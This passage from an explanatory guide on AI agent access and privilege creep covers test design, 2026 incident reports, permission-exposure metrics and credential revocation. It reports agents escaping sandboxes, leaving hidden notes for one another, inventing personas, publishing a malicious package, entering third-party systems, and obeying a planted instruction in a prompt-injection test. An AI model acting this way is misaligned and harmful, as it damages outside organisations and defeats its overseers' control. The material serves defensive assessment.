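2. Put the agent in a container with no real credentials, a copy of the usual tools and a fake hosting service that accepts sign-ups. Leave the sign-up working, because a blocked one would show only that the block works.
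3. Make some of the permitted tools fail on the first call.
4. Run every task twice from the same starting state, once with the sentence and once without it.
5. Count sign-ups from the fake service's own records, and check separately whether the agent finished the task.

The comparison depends on the tasks where the two versions differ. Suppose that in 60 tasks, the agent opens an account in 12 without the sentence and in 3 with it. If 2 tasks are in both groups, the agent opens an account only without the sentence in 10 tasks and only with it in 1. If the sentence had no effect, each of those 11 tasks would be equally likely to differ in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would then be 2 × (1 + 11) / 2¹¹, or about 0.012. This is McNemar's test, which Qu and colleagues also used for their pairs.

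The sentence very probably helps, but 60 tasks give only a rough estimate of how much. The rate fell by 15 percentage points, plus or minus about 10. Reducing that margin of error to 5 points would take about 250 tasks, or 500 runs.

### How many runs a margin of error needs

The number of independent runs needed to estimate a single rate is usually calculated as n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m². Here p is the rate the deployer expects and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence.

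| Expected rate | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 865 |
| 20% | 62 | 246 | 1,537 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |

The smallest figure is the least reliable, because 35 runs at a 10% rate would produce only 3 or 4 cases. Small tests can also give misleading results in practice. One combination of agent and model that Qu and colleagues tested scored 6.6% on the 76 tasks with one random seed and 21.1% with another.

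The formula doesn't work if no run crosses the limit. In that case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n clean runs. Sixty clean runs are therefore compatible with a rate of nearly 5%, and 299 clean runs are needed to show that the rate is below 1%.

These figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, each of the three models with the highest drift rates drifted in about 85% of its runs on the tasks where it drifted at least once. Under a standard statistical model, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 between runs of the same task, so four runs of one task are worth about 1.2 independent runs. To estimate a 20% rate with a margin of 5 points, the company could write 246 tasks and run each once, or write about 210 and run each four times, for a total of 840 runs.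 Adding new tasks is better than repeating old ones, unless the company wants to know how reliably the agent handles one particular task.

The result is still a rate for tempting tasks only. To estimate the rate in real work, the company has to multiply it by the share of real tasks that are similarly tempting, which it could estimate by reading a sample of past sessions. If the agent crosses the limit in 20% of tempting tasks and 5% of tasks are tempting, it crosses in 1% of all tasks. Over 100 tasks, that gives a 63% chance of at least one account that isn't in the access record.

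## Reading the incidents in which agents gained access

In 2026, several organisations reported that agents had entered real systems or accounts that nobody meant them to use, or had used permitted access in ways nobody expected. Someone who classifies agents needs four facts from each report: the agent's recorded access, the access it gained, who noticed and how long that took, and what changed afterwards.

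### The model that posted to public GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, it had to improve on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside connections. The model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions are to submit results on GitHub.

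The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent about an hour getting out of the sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then proposed its code change in the benchmark's public repository. It had gained internet access and a way to publish.

OpenAI doesn't report who noticed the post or how soon, only that staff closed it quickly. By then other participants had seen the method, and six later record-setting submissions cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark.

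After this and similar failures, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions and can pause them, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model connected to its user's other machines without a good reason, then tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. The harm may have been small, but a record of exercised access would need a new entry for each machine the model connected to.

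### Hugging Face and four other services

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were nominally in a highly isolated environment, with network access only to an internal service that supplied software packages. The service was a private mirror, but it could connect to the internet because it had to download the packages. A graph of the agents' reachable access therefore needed an edge from the agents to the service and another from the service to the internet.

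The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins two months before the test, while the company was training the model that later did most of the damage.

| Date | What agents could newly do | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Leave notes for one another in the package service | Nothing reported |
| 26 May | Connect to the internet | In late May, an internal team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access |
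| 26 June | Administer the package service | Nothing reported |
| 4 to 8 July | Get both the notes and the internet back after staff rebuilt the service | An outage led staff to open a security incident |
| 10 July | Use 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials that had write access | Nothing reported |
| 11 and 12 July | Run commands on Hugging Face's servers and collect more credentials there | Hugging Face stopped the activity and disclosed it on 16 July |
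| 19 July | Administer one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert at OpenAI, which made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and took limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system.

The agents also used credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI listed four accounts on four other services. The agents passed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI had also found a few such accounts in other evaluations. Gulf News, citing Reuters, reports that one affected account belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, which said its own platform was not compromised. For an agent that can reach the internet, reachable access includes every working credential that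 anyone has published by accident, and no assessor can list them all.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts from a conference talk that OpenAI found out when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. An entry reading "no internet access" had been false for some runs since 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion. The people who handled the July outage didn't know about the notes a colleague's team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

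Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account of the missed signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July.

OpenAI has since taken the model out of use and begun building more isolated sandboxes. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires software that reads the model's written reasoning during all training and evaluation with tools. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But it tuned that monitoring with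 hindsight during the investigation, so this test favors the monitoring.

Task difficulty also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. A company that gives its agent an impossible job and no good way to stop may see something similar on a smaller scale.

### Three incidents in Anthropic's tests

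OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, the models entered the real systems of three organisations. The task in each was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. The models were supposed to have no internet access, and their instructions said so, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had misunderstood each other.

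Three models were involved, and each gained something different:

- Claude Opus 4.7 entered the same real company in four runs. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 opened a mailbox and an account on PyPI, the Python registry, and published a malicious package there. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and used to reach more of its infrastructure.
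- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's web application.

The Mythos 5 run is the most useful incident for drawing access graphs. One open connection led to a mailbox, an account, a published package and a stranger's credentials, none of which would appear in a list of the agent's tools. The model also tried and failed to get a phone number, so a service that required one might have stopped it.

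The earliest incident dates to April, but nobody linked any of the three to Anthropic until it began its review on 23 July. Anthropic had found all three by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing. PyPI's security systems had removed the package automatically, but the removal didn't lead anyone to the agent that had published it.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began. It plans to monitor transcripts continuously and check its vendors more rigorously. It sees the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of the open connection but a less convincing one of Opus 4.7's behaviour. In all four of its runs, the model eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The newest model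 did stop when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three isolated incidents, and a deployer shouldn't count on an agent to notice that its access record is wrong.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The test in which agents invented online personas differs from the others because internet access was planned. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute granted access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. The instructions did not forbid agents to contact outsiders.

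AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. Mythos 5 must therefore have gone beyond the scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%.

In the most serious case AISI found, the agent invented the personas to get malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts it had opened, and agents in later runs found and used those accounts. Each run had its own isolated machine, but the accounts still existed after the run ended, so the access one run gained became part of the next run's reachable access.

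The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems, and staff ended every run within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring because no system was monitoring the agents' actions as they worked.

Since then, AISI has begun adding finer network controls and live monitoring to these tests. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. They will also check that each task has a permitted solution, since a mistake in the prompt made some tasks look impossible within the rules. Agents also overstepped in some runs that were set up correctly. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is outside these conditions.

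### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medical care when it entered an Australian government system, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In theory, that task calls for published figures. Based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

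Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server and read it back. The agent could now write to a government server, although its research task needed only read access. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

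| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |

OpenAI found the case while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It reported the case by email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message waited almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the case nine days after the email. According to Cyprus Mail, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was "deeply disappointed" by the delay and that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

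The government set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to carry out a rapid review. Information Age reports that the incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### Instinct and the code in the mailbox

Instinct is a personal assistant that users connect to their email. One tester had given it permission to read her mailbox. Captain Compliance, a company that sells compliance software, reports on its blog that Instinct took a sign-up code from her email to finish a restaurant reservation on the booking service Resy. Permission to read mail had also let it complete a registration with another company. The tester noticed this herself, though Captain Compliance doesn't say when, and no resulting change has been reported in her case.

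The AI Incident Database has two reports about Instinct from 21 August. In one, Instinct sent a harmless email from an investor's account without her approval, and she disconnected it. According to the database, Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. In the other, a user disconnected her Google account and found three hours later that Instinct could still summarise her old emails, because it had kept copies. There is no confirmation that Instinct could still open the account itself.

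This evidence is much weaker than the rest because it relies on what users said, with no published logs. But their reports are easy to believe, since an agent with access to an inbox can read a code sent by email like any other message.

### Tests, ordinary use and access that somebody gave

Only Instinct was in ordinary use. The other five cases happened inside the organisations that build or test the models, mostly without the protections that customers get. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation and found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and instructions of its public product. OpenAI measured this itself, on one kind of task, but the result is a good reason not to apply the July events directly to a booking agent.

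But the test setting doesn't explain everything. In three of the five test cases, the agent's job was to break into something. The other two agents had ordinary jobs, improving a benchmark and researching public spending, and still went past their limits.

| Case | What somebody had allowed | What nobody had allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | Posting to Slack | Posting to public GitHub |
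| Hugging Face | Installing packages | The internet, Hugging Face's servers, four accounts elsewhere, an OpenAI cluster |
| Anthropic | Internet access, by mistake | The systems of three organisations |
| AISI | Internet access, on purpose | False identities, malicious code |
| Medicare portal | Research on public spending | Internal files on the server |
| Instinct | Reading the user's email | Unclear, since the code was in the email |

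The remedy depends on the column. At AISI, and probably with Instinct, the list of grants stayed accurate, but people read it too narrowly. An assessor can correct that at the first assessment by treating "internet access" as the ability to write to strangers and open accounts, and "read email" as the ability to receive login codes. In the Anthropic case the record was wrong from the start, and trying to connect from inside the test machine would have shown it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the Hugging Face incident, but the agents still got out. Such a limit needs monitoring as well as testing, and the record should include the date of the last check.

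### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

Single cases attract attention because they are unusual. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns across many cases. They took the 3,754 records held in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, on 17 June 2026. They picked out candidates by product name, by the tag "agentic" and by the words "agent" or "bot" in the title, which left 950 after they removed duplicates. They checked each against its news sources and dropped 255 that involved no real agent, caused no actual failure or had nothing to do with the interaction between an agent and people, leaving 695. The six cases above are not among them because they all came to light after 17 June.

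Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of the incidents and grouped the descriptions into types of failure. The team revised the types more than sixteen times and ended with 12, and one incident can belong to several. Both researchers then coded the same 139 incidents separately. Their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the types, where 1 is perfect. They also classified every incident by autonomy. In 453 incidents a person took part at every step (low autonomy), and in 242 the agent led (high autonomy).

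The type closest to privilege creep is "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions given for one purpose gradually extend to others. Wang and colleagues describe it as a grant that stays available after its original conditions have changed, without anyone renewing, narrowing or revoking it. It covers 44 incidents, 28 at high autonomy. At low autonomy, the usual result was disclosure. For example, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private.

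At high autonomy, incidents more often ended with the agent taking an action. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug using the elevated access of the engineer who assigned it. Changes to the live system normally needed approval from two people, but the inherited access let Kiro proceed without it. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, and an AWS service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. This was at least the second such disruption in a matter of months, and Amazon tightened its review rules afterwards.

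In the Kiro case, the agent had the engineer's access from the moment it took the job, so a classification would have been wrong on the first day. This is a case of ambient authority more than of authority stretching over time. The Copilot case is a better example of access that outlived its reason. Anyone who uses the 44 incidents to decide how often to reassess an agent should separate the two kinds, because reassessment helps only when access has outlived its reason.

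Useful cases also appear under other headings. For example, Wang and colleagues list the PocketOS incident as a failure that left no time to intervene. A coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups in about nine seconds, using a token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletion, so an entry naming only its purpose would not have shown the danger.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

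Overextended authority appears in 12% of the high-autonomy incidents and 4% of the others. This difference doesn't establish that autonomy triples the risk, and Wang and colleagues decline to draw inferences of this kind. Their high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between old and new systems. The repositories also probably over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. The search missed some incidents too. In a sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, the researchers found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that it missed roughly 230 in total.

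Reports that give a total number of runs make it possible to calculate a rate, but the rates differ widely. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about 1 in 23,500, and AISI's ten out of 122 are about 1 in 12. All of AISI's runs used hard tasks with an open connection, while Anthropic counted any evaluation run in which a model could have got online, and many of those runs may have given it no reason to try. Neither figure can be taken as the rate for a booking agent.

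These reports leave out the cases that nobody noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic reached, and the Australian agency, learned of the access only because the developer told them. Anthropic looked because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found the Medicare case by going back through old runs. The number of known incidents therefore depends on who has searched, and a rise in reports after July 2026 may partly reflect more searching. The reported delays are also minimums for the wider problem, since the delay in a case that never surfaces has no end.

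Incident repositories also leave out tasks that went well. Wang and colleagues note that the entries omit how autonomously the agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, and whether anyone could undo the result. A company can collect all of this for its own agents if it keeps transcripts of uneventful runs as well as troubled ones. Anthropic could calculate its incident rate only because it still had records of the other 141,000 runs.

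## Taking access back when it is no longer needed

Privilege creep happens within a task when an agent keeps permissions it needed only for an earlier step. The booking agent, for example, still has a working deploy token and push permission after the page is online. Privilege creep also happens across an organisation, as keys and accounts from finished projects pile up, sometimes for years. People quickly notice a missing permission because something stops working, but nothing breaks when they forget to revoke an old one.

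### Measuring creep within one task

At each step of a task, Yu and colleagues compare the permissions an agent can use with the smallest set that the step needs, and count the surplus. They then add up the surplus over all the steps:

CSE = Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

CSE stands for capability-step exposure. Aₜ is the set of permissions the agent can reach just before its call at step t, and Pₜ is the set that step t needs. Each unneeded permission adds 1 to the total for every step it stays usable.

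In the smallest example, an agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each step needs one permission that the others don't.

| How the agent gets its permissions | Surplus at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each when first needed, then kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A lease that expires after each step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

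In all three cases, the agent can finish the task and a check on each call would approve every one, so a log of approved and refused calls would look the same.

Half of the total of 6 comes from permissions granted before the agent needed them, and half from permissions kept after their last use. Only the permissions kept too long are privilege creep. Granting permissions on demand prevents only the early grants, so a deployer who relies on step-up requests reduces exposure but not creep.

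Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 simulated workflows from storage, communication and cloud operations. They added a fourth arrangement, full access, in which the agent can use every permission in its field. The table shows the averages.

| Arrangement | Total | Granted too early | Kept after last use | Never needed | Permissions still usable at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 22.33 |
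| The task's permissions, all at the start | 26 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| On demand, then kept | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| A lease for each step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing an agent's access from full to only what its task needs removes 78% of the total, but it does not reduce permission creep, which stays at 13 until permissions start to expire.

These numbers follow from how the researchers built the workflows. Every step needs exactly one permission and no permission is needed twice, so a workflow of n steps scores n(n − 1) if the agent gets every permission at the start and half that if it gets them on demand. For seven steps, the scores are 42 and 21. The 91.33 depends on how many unneeded permissions the researchers put in each field. The table helps separate three problems that have different remedies, but it doesn't measure how much creep real agents have.

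The lease's score of 0 deserves the most caution. The lease follows the same list of needs that the researchers use for scoring, whereas a real deployer has to guess what the next step requires. The workflows also have no retries or branches, and either would cause trouble for a real lease. For example, if a call fails after its permission has expired, the agent has to request permission again.

### What a lease does when the model is fooled

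Yu and colleagues also ran a small test in which a live model, Qwen2 7B, had to read a message, draft a reply, send the approved reply and archive the original. In half of the 24 runs, the delivery receipt contained a planted instruction to send a second message to an outsider.

The model followed the planted instruction and tried to send the second message in all 12 of those runs. It succeeded in the 9 where it still had permission to send. In the other 3, only the expired permission stopped it. It completed the real task every time. The test covered one model, one task and one planted instruction, and the three repetitions of each setup gave identical results, so it doesn't show how often leases would help elsewhere.

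A deployer who can't predict each step could get much of this protection by limiting how many times the agent can use a permission. A limit of one message would have blocked the second message. Having the permission expire at the end of the task would not have blocked it, because the task was still unfinished when the agent read the receipt: the agent had yet to archive the original.

### The booking agent's five additions

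The count below applies the measure to the booking agent, on the assumption that the agent gained each of its five additions at the step that first needed it and kept them all. It leaves out the four entries the agent started with.

| Step | Additions the step needs | Additions the agent can use | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install packages and write the page | Packages | 1 | 0 |
| Connect the database server and store test bookings | Packages, database server | 2 | 0 |
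| Build the page and publish it | Packages, deploy token | 3 | 1 |
| Push the code to the main branch | Push permission | 4 | 3 |
| Write the skill file | Skill file | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **8** |

The total of 8 would have been 18 if the company had granted everything at the start, and 0 with perfect leases. The skill file isn't really a permission, but leaving it out doesn't change the total, because the agent wrote it in the last step.

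The count gives the database server, which can run any query, the same weight as the packages. Yu and colleagues define a weighted version in which riskier permissions count for more. If the company gives the server a weight of 5 and everything else a weight of 1, the total rises to 20, of which the server accounts for 15. The company should choose the weights before it sees the result, as the researchers did, because it could otherwise adjust them until the agent looked safe.

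Most of the exposure comes after the task. Not counting the skill file, four additions still work the next morning. If the agent then spends 20 steps on something unrelated, they add 80 to the total, compared with 8 for the whole afternoon. Making permissions expire when the task ends would prevent the 80, though not the 8. It also doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's steps, so it is a better starting point for most deployers than step-by-step leases.

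### How much unused access organisations have

A non-human identity is an account, key or certificate used by software rather than a person. Companies usually close a person's account when that person leaves, but no such event marks the end of a script or an agent's task.

Nearly all published figures on these identities come from companies that sell tools for managing them. The most quoted recent one is from Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), in which 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers reported an average of 109 machine identities for every human. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) gives 144 to 1. That figure is based on a scan of more than 27 million identities in companies' systems, according to Cabra's *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*. Veza found 17 to 1 in its own dataset, and the security company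 Silverfort gives 50 to 1 in BetaNews' *Why non-human identities are a security priority*.

| Company | Method | Non-human identities per human | Finding on access that nobody manages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Survey | 109 | Organisations grant 39% of privileged access only when it is needed |
| Entro Security | Scan | 144 | 1 in 20 machine identities on AWS has full administrator rights |
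| Veza | Permission data | 17 | 38% of accounts are dormant and 8% of identities are orphaned |
| Silverfort | Company data | 50 | 40% of non-human identities in the cloud have no owner |

The ratios differ by a factor of more than eight partly because the companies count different things. Palo Alto Networks includes secrets, certificates, tokens and AI agents, and agents make up 79 of its 109. Without them, the ratio would be 30 to 1. The booking agent would appear once in an inventory of agents but at least four times in an inventory of credentials, for the repository, the database server, the hosting account and the forgotten cloud key. The count of people can vary too, because one person may have several accounts.

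The method also affects the figures. Survey respondents have to estimate, and many can't know the answer. Only 5.7% of organisations say they can accurately inventory all their non-human identities, according to BetaNews. A scan counts what is there, but only in the systems connected to the scanner, and the companies that buy one may be those with the most to find.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Palo Alto Networks' *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (2026) gives a ratio of 82 to 1 for the year before. Unless more than half of those 82 were already agents, the number of other machine identities per person must have fallen to 30 within a year. The same respondents expect machine identities to grow by 77% over the next year, so a change in how people counted seems more likely. Entro's ratio rose from 92 to 144 in a year, and part of that rise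 may come from scanning a different set of companies.

The ratio is therefore of little use for classifying access. It matters more how many identities have no owner, have gone unused or have kept the same key for a long time. These figures also vary between vendors. Veza's 8% of orphaned identities is far below the 40% of orphaned accounts, meaning accounts whose users have gone, that Orchid Security reports in Global Cybersecurity Network's *Two-Thirds of Nonhuman Accounts Are Unseen and Unmanaged*. The age of keys is less well documented, but ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, on a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, reports that companies leave high-privilege keys unchanged for months or years. In 2024, Entro found that 91% of former employees' tokens were still active, according to Help Net Security's *The proliferation of non-human identities*.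 Even if the true share were half that, companies would often be failing to revoke access when an employee's departure gives them an obvious prompt.

One respondent to the Palo Alto Networks survey wrote that login credentials "often remain active for years after a project has been completed". In the same survey, 91% of respondents believe they can quickly contain a compromised AI agent, but only 37% of organisations have a way to revoke an agent's credentials. Some of the others may plan to switch the agent off, but that works only if nobody else has a copy of its key.

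Unused access is spread unevenly. Veza says in a release that 0.01% of non-human identities control 80% of all cloud permissions. If that is even roughly right, a company with 10,000 such identities should look for the one or two that can do almost everything before it reviews the thousands that can do little.

### The stolen key at METR

METR, the research organisation that reviewed the Hugging Face incident, lost a key through a series of events that began with an agent. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented cloud computer, which the researcher had deliberately made reachable from the internet behind a Google login (METR, 2026). An app on the machine, largely written by AI, had a flaw that silently switched the login off, and for several days anyone could use it.

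METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. After finding the machine, the attacker asked an agent on it for its API key, and the agent gave it. The attacker then added a login to the machine and used the key for three weeks. The stolen model use would have cost about $600,000, but the AI company had given METR the credits for free.

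METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice:

- It often runs large evaluations and is used to odd errors about usage limits, so more of them didn't stand out.
- Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that had hit those limits.
- It wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill would have revealed the theft, and there was no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

Once METR recognised that the extra use wasn't an evaluation, it traced the use to the researcher's machine, revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine and wiped the laptop. It found no sign that the attacker had got anything beyond the one key. METR has since restricted the use of its credentials on outside machines, added spending alerts where it can, and made its credentials expire sooner.

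An expiry date alone might not have ended this theft, because the attacker could log in to the machine and could have taken each new key it fetched. A daily spending limit of $1,000 would have held the loss to about $21,000 even if nobody had noticed the theft.

METR sorts its data and credentials into four levels of sensitivity and puts keys for public models in the second lowest. That level accurately described the data the key could open but not how much it could spend, and a record of an agent's keys needs to include both.

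### Issuing access so that it ends

The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct standards work on agents' credentials. Its six authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, which is still not a finished standard. Deployers can already follow much of what the draft recommends.

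Before the agent gets a key, somebody should name the person responsible for it. That person receives the alerts, decides whether to renew the key and can cancel it. For the booking agent's deploy token, it could be the developer who asked for the page. If the developer leaves, closing their account should require handing over or cancelling every key they are responsible for.

Whoever creates a key should set its end date at the same time, because nobody has a reason to come back and do it later. The July version of the IETF (2026) draft says that an agent's credentials must have an explicit expiry time and should be short-lived. It treats every renewal as a chance to recheck the agent's software and surroundings. Some agents can renew their access without a person, so an end date limits privilege creep only if renewal depends on the task still being open, for example on an open ticket that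 names its owner.

Where a service allows it, the company should use workload credentials instead of stored keys. The platform that runs the agent confirms the agent's identity and gives it a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. The agent exchanges this credential for a token to the service it needs. Once the platform stops confirming the agent's identity, the agent can't get new tokens, and there is no long-lived key to find. The IETF draft calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because they usually last a long time and are hard to replace. It also says the model must never have access to credentials. An agent built that way could not have told METR's attacker its key, though someone with a login to the machine might still have found it.

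*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a separate draft from Anthropic, adapts this approach to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent an identifier and never reuses it. This helps with privilege creep, because a new agent can't inherit a permission that somebody forgot to remove from a retired one.

Many services still accept only an API key, including the hosting company in the invented example. The company running the agent can keep the deploy token in a separate program that publishes on the agent's behalf, and give the token the shortest expiry the host allows.

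### Closing the booking task

When a task ends, its owner has to separate the access the finished product still needs from the access only the agent needed. For example, closing the hosting account for a published web page would take the page offline.

| Addition | What the page still needs | What to take from the agent | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 packages | The ones built into it | The container they are installed in | Start a new container and list its packages |
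| Database server | The database, through a credential of its own | The connection and the agent's credential | Call a read-only tool with the old credential |
| Hosting account | The account, in the company's name | The deploy token | Try to publish a test page with the old token |
| Push permission | Nothing | The grant, and any saved rule that allows pushes | Try to push a harmless change from the agent's credential |
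| Skill file | Nothing | Any copy of the token | Search the file for the token |

If the page had been only an experiment, the owner would cancel the token and then close the hosting account as well. In either case, the owner has to cancel the token at the service that issued it, because deleting the agent's copy doesn't remove any others, such as the one Stripe stores.

### Checking that the revocation worked

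A "token revoked" message is weak evidence that access has ended, because some services never ask the issuer whether a token is still valid. The IETF draft describes two ways for a service to check a token. It can ask the issuer whether the token is active, or it can validate a self-contained token by itself. A service that validates tokens by itself will keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires, unless the issuer notifies it. The draft therefore lets services subscribe to revocation notices and requires any service that receives one to stop using stored tokens and earlier decisions.

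The only convincing test is to use the old credential and see it fail:

1. Keep one copy of the credential somewhere the agent can't read.
2. Make a harmless call with it before cancelling it, to prove that the test can succeed.
3. Cancel the credential at the issuer, then repeat the call every few minutes until the service refuses it.
4. Try to renew the credential, since some services cancel a token but leave the right to request a new one.
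5. Delete the copy, and write down how long the refusal took.

The second step matters because a call with a mistake in it will fail whether or not the revocation worked. Comparing the time in the last step across services is also useful. Palo Alto Networks recommends tracking the average time to revoke an agent's credentials, and a deployer who knows that one host takes an hour to revoke them can give tokens for that host a shorter lifetime.

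Cancelling access doesn't delete what the agent has already copied, such as the old emails that Instinct kept. The owner of the booking task should therefore also delete any customer records in the agent's notes and container.

People can also undo a revocation without realising it. During a separate wave of attacks in May, METR took a number of public services offline, including one with a flaw that exposed unpublished data. A few days later it put that service back online without noticing the flaw, which an outside security researcher eventually reported. The attackers never tried it again. Repeating the test a week after the task closes would catch a key or connection that somebody had switched back on.

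## Recording access as it changes

The owner of the booking task can cancel only the access that is on somebody's list. A declared record, which people write, mostly covers granted access. An observed record, which software builds from what the agent does, covers exercised access. If nobody knew about the developer's cloud key and the agent never used it, neither record would include it.

### What people write down

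*AgentRiskBOM* (June 2026) proposes a declared record kept as a structured file. BOM stands for bill of materials, the manufacturing term for a list of parts. The table shows the file's ten groups of fields and, for the booking agent, what an assessor would probably change in each by evening.

| Group | What it covers | Change by evening |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment | The purpose now includes a booking page |
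| Model | Provider, model, version | None |
| Prompts and policy | Fingerprints of the prompts, rules for changing them | None, unless the skill file counts as a prompt |
| Tools | Source, permissions, side effects, risk tier | Six database tools, publishing on the hosting account |
| Memory and data | Data sources, their sensitivity, how long the agent keeps data | Customers' bookings, skill file |
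| Orchestration | Framework, step limit, network access, sandbox | None |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, riskiest tool, approvals, emergency stop | Possibly a riskier top tool, and the standing push permission |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory | None |
| Audit | Which logs exist | None |
| Provenance | Who made the file and when, links to other inventories | A new date, and 14 packages in the linked software inventory |

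The file also covers the scope of the agent's credentials, so the deploy token belongs there. An assessor who doesn't know the token's scope can enter "unknown". This is more honest than leaving the field out, but if the scope is "unknown" in two successive versions, comparing them won't show whether it changed.
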